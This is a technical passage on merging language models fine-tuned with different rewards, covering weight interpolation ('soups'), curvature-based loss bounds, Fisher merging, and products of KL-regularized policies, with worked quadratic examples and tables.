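The second weight is 0 in both single-reward models but positive in the best compromise. Averaging the two models therefore cannot produce that compromise, even with a separate coefficient for each weight.

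Toure and colleagues prove that two quadratic rewards always have a convex front, whatever their Hessians, so weighted training can find all of it even when the Pareto set is curved. They also show that the front is vertical at one end and horizontal at the other, so near a single-reward model, a tiny loss in its own reward brings a much larger gain in the other. This is also true of the soup. Moving a tenth of the way from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ lowers the first reward by 1% of the gap between its values at the two models and raises the second by 19% of its gap. Interpolation can therefore look like a good trade-off even when better models lie off the segment.

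### The exact loss for two rewards

In their Lemma 3, Ramé and colleagues measure the loss for two quadratic rewards with diagonal Hessians. Reward $i$ then falls by $\eta_{ij}$ times the squared distance from its peak in weight $j$, and the weights do not interact. Each weight has its own best compromise, a fraction

$$\hat\lambda_j=\frac{\mu_2\eta_{2j}}{\mu_1\eta_{1j}+\mu_2\eta_{2j}}$$

of the way from its value in $\theta_1$ to its value in $\theta_2$. This is the coefficient from the case of shared curvature, applied to one weight at a time. A soup has to use a single $\lambda$ for all of them.

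Completing the square for each weight shows that the soup with coefficient $\lambda$ on the second model falls short of the optimum by

$$\sum_jp_j(\lambda-\hat\lambda_j)^2,\qquad p_j=(\mu_1\eta_{1j}+\mu_2\eta_{2j})\,\delta_j^2 .$$

The number $p_j$ says how much a mistake in weight $j$ matters. It is large if the two models differ a lot in that weight and the weighted reward is sensitive to it. The best single coefficient is the average of the $\hat\lambda_j$, weighted by the $p_j$:

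$$\bar\lambda=\frac{\sum_jp_j\hat\lambda_j}{\sum_jp_j}=\frac{\mu_2\Delta_2}{\mu_1\Delta_1+\mu_2\Delta_2}.$$

As before, $\Delta_i$ is how much reward $i$ drops when we replace its own model with the other one. The right-hand side is the same as under shared curvature, so a developer can find the best point on the segment from the scores of the two single-reward models, whether or not the curvatures match.

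Let $P=\sum_jp_j$, which equals $\mu_1\Delta_1+\mu_2\Delta_2$. The shortfall then splits into two parts:

$$P\,(\lambda-\bar\lambda)^2+P\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\lambda).$$

The variance is that of a random variable that equals $\hat\lambda_j$ with probability $p_j/P$. The first term is the loss from miscalibration, and choosing $\lambda=\bar\lambda$ removes it. The second term is the loss in the lemma. It measures how much the best compromise $\hat\lambda_j$ varies across weights, and no choice of $\lambda$ reduces it. It is zero exactly when $\hat\lambda_j$ is the same for every weight with $p_j>0$.

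### A bound in terms of the curvature ratio

Computing the variance requires the curvature in every direction, which nobody has for a large language model. Ramé and colleagues therefore bound the variance using the curvature ratio $M$, the largest factor by which the two rewards' curvatures differ in any direction.

They use the Bhatia–Davis inequality. If a random quantity $X$ lies between $a$ and $b$ and has mean $m$, then

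$$\mathrm{Var}(X)\le(b-m)(m-a).$$

Since $(b-X)(X-a)$ is never negative, its average is never negative either. Expanding that average and rearranging gives the inequality. The two sides are equal when $X$ takes only the values $a$ and $b$.

Since $\eta_{1j}/\eta_{2j}$ lies between $1/M$ and $M$, every $\hat\lambda_j$ satisfies

$$\frac{\mu_2}{\mu_1M+\mu_2}\le\hat\lambda_j\le\frac{\mu_2M}{\mu_1+\mu_2M}.$$

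Using these limits as $a$ and $b$, and $\bar\lambda$ as the mean, gives the lemma's bound on the loss:

$$\frac{\mu_1^2\mu_2^2\,(M\Delta_1-\Delta_2)(M\Delta_2-\Delta_1)}{\big(\mu_1\mu_2(M-1)^2+M\big)\big(\mu_1\Delta_1+\mu_2\Delta_2\big)} .$$

With equal preferences and $\Delta_1=\Delta_2=\Delta$, this simplifies to

$$\Big(\frac{M-1}{2(M+1)}\Big)^2\Delta .$$

In this case the best soup is the 50:50 average, which scores $0.25\Delta$ higher on the weighted reward than either single-reward model. The last column of the table gives the worst-case ratio of this gain to the gain from an ideal weighted training run.

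| Curvature ratio $M$ | Largest possible loss | Smallest share of the available improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.028Δ | 90% |
| 3 | 0.063Δ | 80% |
| 5 | 0.111Δ | 69% |
| 10 | 0.167Δ | 60% |
| 100 | 0.240Δ | 51% |
| no limit | 0.250Δ | 50% |

A twofold difference in curvature therefore has little effect, while a tenfold difference can lose 40% of the improvement. Ramé and colleagues likewise conclude that soups are close to optimal at $M=2$ and that the guarantee is looser at $M=10$. As $M$ grows without limit, the bound approaches $0.25\Delta$, which is also the gap between the best soup and a model that attains both peaks at once, so the bound becomes uninformative.

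A single model can maximize both rewards even when averaging the single-reward models doesn't find it. Suppose fine-tuning starts from weights $(x,y)=(0,0)$ with rewards $-(x-1)^2$ and $-(y-1)^2$. The single-reward models are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, their average is $(0.5,0.5)$, and $\Delta=1$ for both rewards. The average scores $-0.25$ on each reward, but $(1,1)$ scores 0 on both. This loss is the largest possible, even though the rewards don't conflict. Each reward depends on a different weight, and averaging undoes half of each improvement.

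This complicates how Ramé and colleagues apply their lemma to conflicting rewards. They found that soups did worse relative to weighted training when the rewards were less similar, and they suggest that more diverse rewards differ more in curvature, which would raise $M$. They may be right, but the lemma does not imply this. Two rewards with distant peaks and equal curvature conflict strongly, yet interpolation is exact for them. Distance can still matter because, as they also note, models trained on strongly opposed rewards may end up so far apart that linear mode connectivity breaks down.

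The bound based on $M$ can also greatly overstate the loss, because a single unimportant direction can determine $M$. Suppose preferences are equal and 99% of the total $P$ comes from directions in which the two rewards are equally curved. The remaining 1% is split evenly between directions in which the first reward is 100 times as sharply curved as the second and directions in which the reverse is true. Then $M=100$ and the bound is $0.240\Delta$, but the actual loss is $0.0024\Delta$. A large $M$ therefore weakens the guarantee without showing that the soup is bad.

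### Dropping the diagonal assumption

The lemma assumes diagonal Hessians. Ramé and colleagues defend this by citing an old observation that networks' Hessians are dominated by their diagonals, especially late in training. They add that the two Hessians need only be co-diagonalizable, meaning that one change of coordinates makes both diagonal. Such a change always exists for two positive-definite matrices. It may not be a rotation, but the lemma does not need one. Requiring a rotation would be a real restriction, because the Hessians would then need to have the same principal axes.

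To construct it, first rescale the space so that the first reward becomes round. The matrix $C=A_1^{-1/2}A_2A_1^{-1/2}$ describes the second reward in the new coordinates. It is symmetric and positive definite, so it has the form $C=QDQ^\top$, where $Q$ is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and $D$ is diagonal. Now let $S=A_1^{-1/2}Q$ and write $\theta=Sz$. In the coordinates $z$, the two curvature matrices are

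$$S^\top A_1S=I,\qquad S^\top A_2S=D .$$

Both are diagonal. The change of coordinates is linear, so averaging commutes with it:

$$S^{-1}\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,S^{-1}\theta_i .$$

A soup therefore remains a soup in the new coordinates, with the same coefficients. The models' scores don't change either, so neither do the $\Delta_i$. Lemma 3 thus holds for any two quadratic rewards with positive-definite curvature matrices. The entries of $D$ are then the ratios of the second reward's curvature to the first's, and $M$ is the larger of the largest entry and the reciprocal of the smallest.

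$M$ depends on the eigenvectors of the two matrices as well as their eigenvalues. In the example from *Hedging on the Frontier* with $\sigma=0.5$, both matrices have eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, but the first reward is sharpest along $(1,1)$, where the second is flattest, and the reverse holds along $(1,-1)$. The ratio is therefore $1.5/0.5=3$. Since $\Delta=4$ for both rewards, the bound at equal preferences is $0.0625\times4=0.25$. The midpoint scores $-1$ on each reward and the optimum, $(0,0.5)$, scores $-0.75$, so the actual loss is also 0.25. The example attains the bound for every $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, so improving the lemma would require more information than $M$, the preferences and the $\Delta_i$.

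The argument does not extend to three rewards. Consider the curvature matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}2.5&1.5\\1.5&2.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new axes must be perpendicular to keep the first matrix diagonal, and they must be the original axes to keep the second diagonal as well. The third matrix is diagonal only in axes turned by 45 degrees, so no coordinates make all three diagonal. With three rewards, the lemma still applies to users who give one of them no weight, since only two matrices then matter. For other users, $\hat\theta(\mu)$ still gives the optimum, but the loss no longer reduces to disagreement among separate directions, so finding it requires minimizing the quadratic shortfall over all the averaged models.

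### The two-weight example in full

The rewards from *Bone Soups* have diagonal Hessians, so each quantity in the lemma is easy to compute. At equal preferences, the two weights contribute as follows.

| Weight | $\eta_{1j}$ | $\eta_{2j}$ | Best coefficient $\hat\lambda_j$ | Importance $p_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| $y$ | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 10 |

The best single coefficient is $(4\times0.5+10\times0.8)/14=5/7$. It is closer to $0.8$, the best value for the $y$ weight, than to $0.5$ because errors in $y$ reduce the reward more.

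| Model | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Weighted reward | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, $(2,0)$ | −2.00 | −5.00 | −3.500 | 0.900 |
| Best average, $(2.43,-0.43)$ | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.857 | 0.257 |
| Optimum, $(2,-0.6)$ | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.600 | 0 |

Miscalibration accounts for $14\times(0.5-5/7)^2=0.643$ of the midpoint's shortfall. The remaining 0.257 is a failure of coverage, since no weighted average of the two models reaches the optimum. A comparison that tested only the midpoint would make the loss from interpolation look 3.5 times as large as it has to be.

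With $M=4$, $\Delta_1=8$ and $\Delta_2=20$, the lemma's bound is 0.617, which is 2.4 times the actual loss. The bound is loose because it allows for directions in which the first reward is four times as sharp as the second, although none exist here. If we change units by doubling $r_1$, the second reward is between half and twice as sharp as the first, so $M=2$. The preference weights must then become 1/3 and 2/3 to keep the user's ranking of models unchanged. Converted back to the original units, the new bound is exactly the actual loss, 0.257. It therefore makes sense to choose units in which the curvature ratios are spread evenly around 1 before applying the lemma.

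The example also shows that linear mode connectivity does not guarantee that interpolated models are Pareto-optimal. Both rewards are concave, so every interpolated model scores at least the corresponding weighted average of the endpoint scores. The midpoint scores $-2$ and $-5$, well above the endpoint averages of $-4$ and $-10$. Yet a model trained with preferences 70:30 would be at about $(1.6,-0.26)$ and score $-1.96$ and $-4.13$, which beats the midpoint on both rewards.

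For every other average strictly between the peaks, some model is likewise better, because the segment contains either the optimum for every preference or only the optima at its two ends. A slight mismatch in curvature can therefore make coverage fail completely, even though the loss in reward may be negligible. The size of the loss is a more useful measure than whether the soup is exactly Pareto-optimal.

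### Weighting each weight by its curvature

If the loss comes from using one coefficient for every direction, an obvious remedy is to use several. Fisher merging, which Matena and Raffel introduced in 2022, averages models with the formula

$$\Big(\sum_iF_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_iF_i\theta_i ,$$

where $F_i$ is the Fisher information matrix of model $i$. This matrix is an average over data of products of the gradients of the model's log-probabilities, and it measures how much the model's outputs change when its weights do. *Model Merging* (2026) explains the reasoning in Bayesian terms. Fine-tuning leaves some uncertainty about the best weights, and one approximates it by a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution around $\theta_i$ that is narrow in directions of high curvature. The merged model is the one that all the Gaussians together make most probable.

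This formula has the same form as the one for $\hat\theta$ because the logarithm of a Gaussian is a quadratic that peaks at the Gaussian's centre, so maximizing the product of the Gaussians is the same as maximizing a sum of quadratic rewards. Replacing $F_i$ with $\mu_iF_i$ adds the user's preferences. If $F_i$ were proportional to $A_i$, with the same factor for every reward, Fisher merging would recover the whole Pareto set without further training, whether or not the set is curved.

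The full matrix has as many rows and columns as the model has weights, so nobody can store it for a large network. Practitioners keep only the diagonal, which gives each weight its own coefficient. In the *Bone Soups* example, the curvature matrices are diagonal, and weighting by their entries gives the exact optimum, $(2,-0.6)$. In the example from *Hedging on the Frontier*, all the diagonal entries equal 1, so diagonal weighting returns the ordinary midpoint and recovers none of the loss. The change of coordinates that extends Lemma 3 doesn't help, because finding it requires the full matrices.

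Ramé and colleagues suggest combining Fisher merging with rewarded soups, but note that computing Fisher matrices is demanding for networks with billions of parameters. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) replace the Fisher diagonal with the running average of each weight's squared gradient, which Adam, a standard training algorithm, already keeps. When they merged eight fine-tuned versions of the language model T5-Large, computing the Fisher diagonals took about eight hours, while loading Adam's averages took less than a tenth of a second. Both methods clearly beat plain averaging. Adam's averages did better than the Fisher diagonals, which Li and colleagues attribute to the instability of multitask merging rather than to a real advantage. Adam's averages sometimes worked poorly when the models were not fully trained. In a second test, on four text-classification tasks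 and with a related merging method, plain averaging was only slightly worse.

These results are encouraging, but the models had learned different tasks from labelled data, whereas a rewarded soup combines models trained with different rewards on the same prompts. The Fisher matrix is a natural substitute for the Hessian when the loss is a negative log-likelihood, as it usually is in supervised training, but an expected reward is not a log-likelihood. Some weights may strongly affect a policy's wording but barely affect its reward, and the Fisher matrix would still give them a large coefficient.

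The variance formula indicates when curvature weighting is worthwhile. If the best coefficient is the same in every direction, curvature weighting gains nothing beyond calibration. *Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (2026) develops a similar idea. It defines the merged model as the point with the smallest total squared distance from the fine-tuned models, with distance measured by the expected Hessian of the losses. It then computes how much the curvatures differ and uses the result to predict, before any merging, whether curvature weighting will beat plain averaging. Its experiments merge image classifiers trained on eight tasks.

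*Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) seems to make the opposite claim, that curvature weighting is particularly effective when the models share the same pattern of diagonal curvature. In the quadratic theory, though, exactly proportional curvatures cancel out of the formula and leave a plain average. The paper's method also uses curvature estimates to choose which of each model's weight changes to remove before merging. Its gains could come from that step, which the quadratic theory doesn't describe.

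### Interpolating between models trained on mixed rewards

Another remedy keeps a single coefficient but starts from models closer to the optimum. A short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so interpolating between two nearby points on the Pareto set loses little. *Bone Soups* applies this by training each of its $n$ models on a mixture with weight $\beta$ on one reward and $(1-\beta)/(n-1)$ on each of the others. The mixtures form the columns of a matrix $B$, and the merging coefficients for a user with preferences $\mu$ are $\lambda=B^{-1}\mu$. The method still needs only one training run per reward, plus short trials to choose $\beta$. The paper compares $\beta=0.6$, 0.7 and 0.8 after 20% of the training steps and keeps the value whose front has the largest hypervolume, a measure of how much of the score space the front dominates.

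In the two-weight example, *Bone Soups* uses mixtures of 60:40 and 40:60, whose optima are $(1.8,-5/11)$ and $(2.2,-5/7)$. Their average, about $(2,-0.58)$, has a weighted reward only 0.0006 below the optimum. A user whose preference matches either mixture gets an exactly optimal model.

The method does better for preferences in the middle of the range but worse at the ends. For a user who cares only about the first reward, $B^{-1}\mu$ gives coefficients of 3 and $-2$. The method then extrapolates along a straight line far beyond the two trained models, while the Pareto set curves away. The result is about $(1,0.06)$ instead of $(1,1)$. The table shows the shortfall in weighted reward for several values of $\beta$. Setting $\beta=1$ gives an ordinary soup with $\lambda=\mu$.

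| $\beta$ | Equal preferences | First reward only | Second reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.063 | 0.498 | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 0.011 | 0.732 | 0.183 |
| 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.874 | 0.219 |

*Bone Soups* advises against a small $\beta$ because it would make the trained models too similar, which the paper says harms linear mode connectivity and control over the output. The table shows another reason, which applies even when the rewards are perfectly quadratic.

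A developer with a larger budget can also train a model on a mix of the rewards and place it between the single-reward models. Suppose we add the 50:50 optimum to the example and interpolate between neighbouring models with the best coefficient. The loss falls from 0.263 to 0.038 at $\mu_2=0.25$, and from 0.092 to 0.005 at $\mu_2=0.75$. When the spacing between models is small, the gap between the curve and the straight line is roughly proportional to the square of the spacing, and the loss to the square of the gap, so halving the spacing cuts the loss by a factor of about 16.

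Ramé and colleagues observed an improvement of this kind in image captioning, where interpolating with a model trained on equal weights of BLEU1 and ROUGE gave a better front than interpolating only the two single-reward models. They acknowledge this as evidence that the original soup was not strictly Pareto optimal, and they recommend training a few mixed models when the budget allows.

Mixed training can also serve other purposes. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) interpolates between two models that generate dangerous traffic situations for testing self-driving cars. One is trained with 90% of the weight on danger and 10% on realism, and the other with the reverse. The paper warns that the path between them is not guaranteed to be globally optimal. In an appendix, it analyses quadratic rewards with equal curvature in every direction.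 Under that assumption, all the optimal models lie on one straight line, so interpolation can match any preference between the two mixtures, and only more extreme preferences require extrapolation. The paper extrapolates to produce situations more dangerous than either model generates.

### Fitting the scores of merged models

MAP, a method for choosing merging coefficients, also uses quadratic functions, but it answers a different question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAP*, start from the task vectors $v_n$, which are the fine-tuned weights minus the starting weights $\theta_0$. They consider all models of the form

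$$\theta_0+\sum_nc_nv_n ,$$

where the coefficients $c_n$ need not sum to 1. For each task, they score a sample of merged models and fit a quadratic function of the coefficients to the results. An evolutionary search then looks for coefficients that are Pareto-optimal according to the fitted functions.

This takes little compute because the quadratics have few unknowns. With $N$ tasks, each quadratic has $(N+1)(N+2)/2$ unknowns, which is 6 for two tasks and 45 for eight, however large the network is. The paper justifies the quadratic form by noting that fine-tuning changes the weights very little. For an image classifier trained on eight tasks, the absolute values in each task vector add up to between 1.1% and 1.7% of the total for the pre-trained weights.

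Small changes make a quadratic approximation more plausible, but they don't make the rewards' curvatures agree, and the fitted functions can't be used to check whether they do. If the columns of a matrix $V$ are the task vectors and $H_n$ is the Hessian for task $n$, the fit estimates $V^\top H_nV$, which describes how a score curves among the merged models. Whether a better model exists elsewhere depends on how the score changes away from the merged models, which the fit doesn't measure.

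In the *Bone Soups* example, a search limited to coefficients that sum to 1 would find the 5/7 average and remove the 0.643 lost to miscalibration. The remaining loss of 0.257 would not appear in the fitted quadratics, even if they were perfectly accurate. Letting the coefficients vary freely can produce models that no average can reach. When the two rewards depend on separate weights, for example, $c=(1,1)$ gives the model that attains both peaks. But even free coefficients for two task vectors cover only a plane in a weight space with billions of dimensions.

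The paper's tests have the same limit because, with two tasks, they use the best results of a grid search over merged models as the true front. Agreement with that front shows that MAP finds good coefficients with little compute, but not how much reward is lost by merging.

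## The optimal policy for a weighted reward under a KL penalty

In the quadratic examples, interpolation lost reward because the rewards had different curvatures. RLHF adds the same KL penalty to every reward, and this penalty has curvature too. The penalty also gives the problem an exact solution if the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. A soup would have to reproduce this optimal policy.

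### The best policy for one reward

Fix a prompt and write $\pi(y)$ for the probability of response $y$. The objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} .$$

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier $\nu$ for the constraint that probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

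$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-\beta-\nu=0 .$$

The last two terms are the same for every response, so

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one scores $\beta$ more than the other, the optimal policy produces it $e\approx2.72$ times as often. The formula resembles Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood.

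The same formula also gives the loss of every other policy. Solving it for the reward gives $r(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)+\beta\log Z$, and putting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximizer. For any policy $\pi$, including an averaged model, the objective is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ below its maximum. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) states this identity as a lemma.

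### The product of the single-reward policies

Let $\pi_i$ be the optimal policy for reward $R_i$, with the same $\beta$ and reference model throughout. For the weighted reward $\sum_i\mu_iR_i$, the exponents add:

$$\pi_\mu(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\prod_i e^{\mu_iR_i(y)/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\prod_i\Big(\frac{\pi_i(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big)^{\mu_i}=\prod_i\pi_i(y)^{\mu_i}.$$

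The reference model cancels because the $\mu_i$ sum to 1. The best policy for the weighted reward is therefore the product of the single-reward policies raised to the powers $\mu_i$, rescaled to sum to 1. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this product to generate text from several single-reward models without further training.

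The logarithm of the product is a weighted average of log-probabilities, up to a constant for each prompt. Interpolating log-probabilities with $\lambda=\mu$ therefore gives the optimal policy exactly, for any rewards. The products also make up the whole Pareto set, because each penalized reward is a strictly concave function of the probabilities, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of the penalized rewards.

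To see how a product of two policies differs from a coin flip between them, suppose there are three possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, and $\beta=0.5$.

| Response | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | $\pi_1$ | $\pi_2$ | Coin flip | Product, equal preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Refusal | 0 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
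| Careful answer | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.58 |

The careful answer is the most likely response under the product of the two policies because neither policy gives it a low probability, although it is not the most likely response under either policy alone. The product's penalized reward is 1.23, about 0.10 higher than the coin flip's.

The product can find this compromise only because the penalty keeps some probability on every response. Shi and colleagues give an example without the penalty. Response 1 scores 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and response 2 does the reverse. Of the other two responses, one scores 0.5 on both rewards and the other scores 0 on both. Training on the first reward puts all the probability on response 1, and training on the second puts it all on response 2. When the two rewards are weighted equally, the best response is the one that scores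 0.5 on both, but the trained policies contain no information about which one that is, so no method of combining them can reliably find it.

A weak penalty creates nearly the same problem. With $\beta=0.05$, a response that scores 2 points below another is less likely by a factor of $e^{40}$. Training will hardly ever sample it, so the trained model's log-probability for it may be far from the optimal value.

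### Unequal penalties

Suppose a developer trains each policy with its own penalty $\beta_i$. Then $R_i$ equals $\beta_i\log(\pi_i/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant, and the best policy for the weighted reward under a penalty $\beta$ is

$$\pi_\mu\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\prod_i\Big(\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big)^{\mu_i\beta_i/\beta}.$$

A natural choice is $\beta=\sum_j\mu_j\beta_j$, since this is the penalty that results from adding up the penalized rewards with weights $\mu_i$. The exponents then sum to 1, the reference model drops out again, and policy $i$ gets the exponent

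$$\frac{\mu_i\beta_i}{\sum_j\mu_j\beta_j}.$$

With $\beta_1=0.05$, $\beta_2=0.2$, equal preferences and an overall penalty of $\beta=0.125$, the exponents are 0.2 and 0.8. The first policy needs a smaller exponent because its weaker penalty made its log-probabilities shift four times as much per point of reward. At any other overall penalty, the reference model also appears in the formula. At $\beta=0.1$, for example, the two policies' exponents would be 0.25 and 1, and the reference model's would be $-0.25$.

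Rescaling a reward has the same effect, because training on $R_i/s_i$ with penalty $\beta$ produces the same policy as training on $R_i$ with penalty $s_i\beta$. A developer who standardizes the rewards before training but states preferences in the original units must therefore multiply each $\mu_i$ by $s_i$ and renormalize.

### Composing policies that are not exact optima

Real training stops before reaching the exact optimum. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) point out in *PoEM* that every policy is still exactly optimal for some reward, and the closed form gives this implicit reward as $\beta\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for a trained policy $\pi_k$. The product of the trained policies is then exactly optimal for the weighted sum of their implicit rewards, however badly each was trained. How well the product serves the developer depends on how far that sum is from the reward the developer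 wants.

Suppose the two rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every response, ignoring any term that depends only on the prompt. Replacing one reward with the other changes any policy's score by at most $\varepsilon$, so the product loses at most $2\varepsilon$. Hamidieh and colleagues also prove a bound on the KL divergence, and multiplying it by $\beta$ shows that the loss is at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$. This second bound is tighter when $\varepsilon<4\beta$. For example, with $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the first bound is 0.1 and the second is 0.0125.

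Shi and colleagues' earlier bound was $2e^{C}L$, where $L$ is the largest error in any response's log-probability under any of the trained policies, and $C$ limits how far those policies and the exact optima are from the reference model. An error of $L$ in the log-probabilities means an error of at most $\beta L$ in the implicit rewards, so the newer argument gives a bound of $\beta L^2/2$, which does not depend on $C$. Both bounds can become large for long responses, because errors in log-probability can add up over hundreds of tokens.

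The typical loss should be much smaller than these worst cases. To second order, it is the variance of the reward error over responses that the product generates, divided by $2\beta$. The exception is a rare response that exploits a flaw in the wanted reward. Such a response may be missing from the sample on which the developer compares the rewards, yet still dominate the outcome of training.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested the formula on policies trained from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and compared each product with a model trained on the combined reward. One experiment used mathematics problems, with one reward for correct answers and another for short responses. The product's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained model's, and its average response length was within 15 tokens, while the best single-reward model could be off by 10 points or 88 tokens. With learned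 reward models and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the products' gain in reward was between 78% and 108% of the trained model's.

Matching the reward is easier than matching the policy. For combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness, the KL divergence from the trained model to the product was still typically 0.58 times its divergence to the reference model. The match was worse for policies trained with DPO, which learns from a fixed set of ranked response pairs. The product recovered most of the reward, but it was closer to the trained policy than the reference model was for only 13 of 32 combined rewards. The formula describes the outcome of weighted training fairly well when each policy learns from its own responses, and less well otherwise.

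A product also costs more to run than a soup, since every model has to process every token.

### Mixing tokens is not mixing responses

The product formula applies to whole responses, and computing it exactly would require a sum over all possible responses. Shi et al. and Hamidieh et al. therefore apply it one token at a time. At each step, they raise each model's next-token probabilities to the power $\mu_i$, multiply them across models, and rescale the results.

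This gives a different policy. Suppose every response has two tokens, and two policies both start with A 50% of the time and B 50% of the time. After A, the first policy continues with C 90% of the time and D 10%, and the second does the opposite. After B, the two agree. With equal preferences, the probabilities are as follows.

| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Product over whole responses | Product token by token |
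|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then C | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| A, then D | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| B, then anything | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.50 |

Before rescaling, the whole-response product gives each of the two responses that start with A a weight of $\sqrt{0.45\times0.05}=0.15$, and gives the responses that start with B a total weight of 0.5. The probability of A is therefore $0.3/0.8=0.375$. Token-wise mixing gives A a probability of 0.5, because both policies do and the mixture at the first token doesn't depend on later tokens. The optimal policy chooses A less often because every continuation of A does badly on one of the rewards.

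The token-wise policy loses $0.032\beta$ here, by the KL identity. Weight interpolation has the same problem. Even if averaging two networks' weights averaged their next-token logits exactly, the interpolated model would start with A half the time. A model trained on the weighted reward could learn the correct probability, 0.375, because its first-token probabilities are not constrained by those of the single-reward models.

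Hamidieh and colleagues estimated this gap for three combined rewards by reweighting samples from the token-wise policy. For responses of up to 96 tokens, the KL divergence from the token-wise policy to the exact product was 0.62 when they combined two rewards, 1.10 for four and 1.59 for eight. Yet switching to the exact product changed the combined reward by at most 0.03 standard deviations and moved the policy further from the model trained on that reward. These estimates are rough because the reweighting left few effective samples in the harder cases. They suggest that token-wise mixing was not the main source of error for these rewards, which measure surface features such as vocabulary. Rewards that depend on an early choice, such as whether to answer at all, could behave more like the two-token example.

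### The penalty as a source of shared curvature

The product formula says nothing yet about weights. Write a fine-tuned model's weights as $\theta_0+\delta$, where $\theta_0$ are the weights of the reference model. The KL divergence is zero at $\delta=0$ and never negative, so its first-order term vanishes there and the leading term is quadratic:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta_0+\delta}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\delta .$$

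$F$ is the Fisher information matrix of the reference model, averaged over the training prompts. It does not depend on the reward, so the quadratic penalty is the same for every single-reward model trained on those prompts.

Suppose the rewards are roughly linear over the distance that fine-tuning covers, so that $R_i(\theta_0+\delta)\approx R_i(\theta_0)+g_i^\top\delta$. The penalized reward is then a quadratic with Hessian $-\beta F$, and it peaks at

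$$\delta_i=\tfrac1\beta F^{-1}g_i .$$

For the weighted reward, the gradient is $\sum_i\mu_ig_i$, and the peak is

$$\tfrac1\beta F^{-1}\sum_i\mu_ig_i=\sum_i\mu_i\delta_i .$$

So interpolation is exact and calibrated. If some weight changes leave the policy unchanged, $F$ has no inverse, but a pseudo-inverse works because the reward gradients have no component in those directions. With unequal penalties, the curvatures are $\beta_iF$ and the best coefficients are $\mu_i\beta_i/\sum_j\mu_j\beta_j$, which are also the exponents in the product formula.

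Here, calibration still holds when a reward's units change, unlike when the curvature came from the rewards. Doubling a linear reward moves the peak of the penalized reward twice as far from the reference model but leaves the curvature at $\beta F$, so $\lambda=\mu$ remains correct for preferences stated in the new units.

The Fisher matrix $F$ used in Fisher merging is the Hessian of the KL penalty at the reference policy, though it may be a poor substitute for a reward's Hessian. When the penalty dominates and all the models share one $F$, Fisher merging reduces to a plain average.

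Rewards also have some curvature of their own. Let $H_i$ be the Hessian of $R_i$ at the reference model, and suppose that $|\delta^\top H_i\delta|\le h\,\delta^\top F\delta$ in every direction, for some $h$ below $\beta$. The curvature of each penalized reward then lies between $\beta-h$ and $\beta+h$ times that of $F$, so the curvature ratio satisfies

$$M\le\frac{\beta+h}{\beta-h}.$$

For two rewards with equal preferences and equal stakes $\Delta$, putting this into the bound from Lemma 3 limits the loss to

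$$\Big(\frac{h}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Delta .$$

| $h/\beta$ | Largest curvature ratio $M$ | Largest possible loss | Smallest share of the available improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.0025Δ | 99% |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 0.016Δ | 94% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.063Δ | 80% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 0.203Δ | 55% |

A stronger penalty makes interpolation more accurate but narrows the range of models it can produce. Doubling $\beta$ halves every $\delta_i$, which brings the single-reward models closer together.

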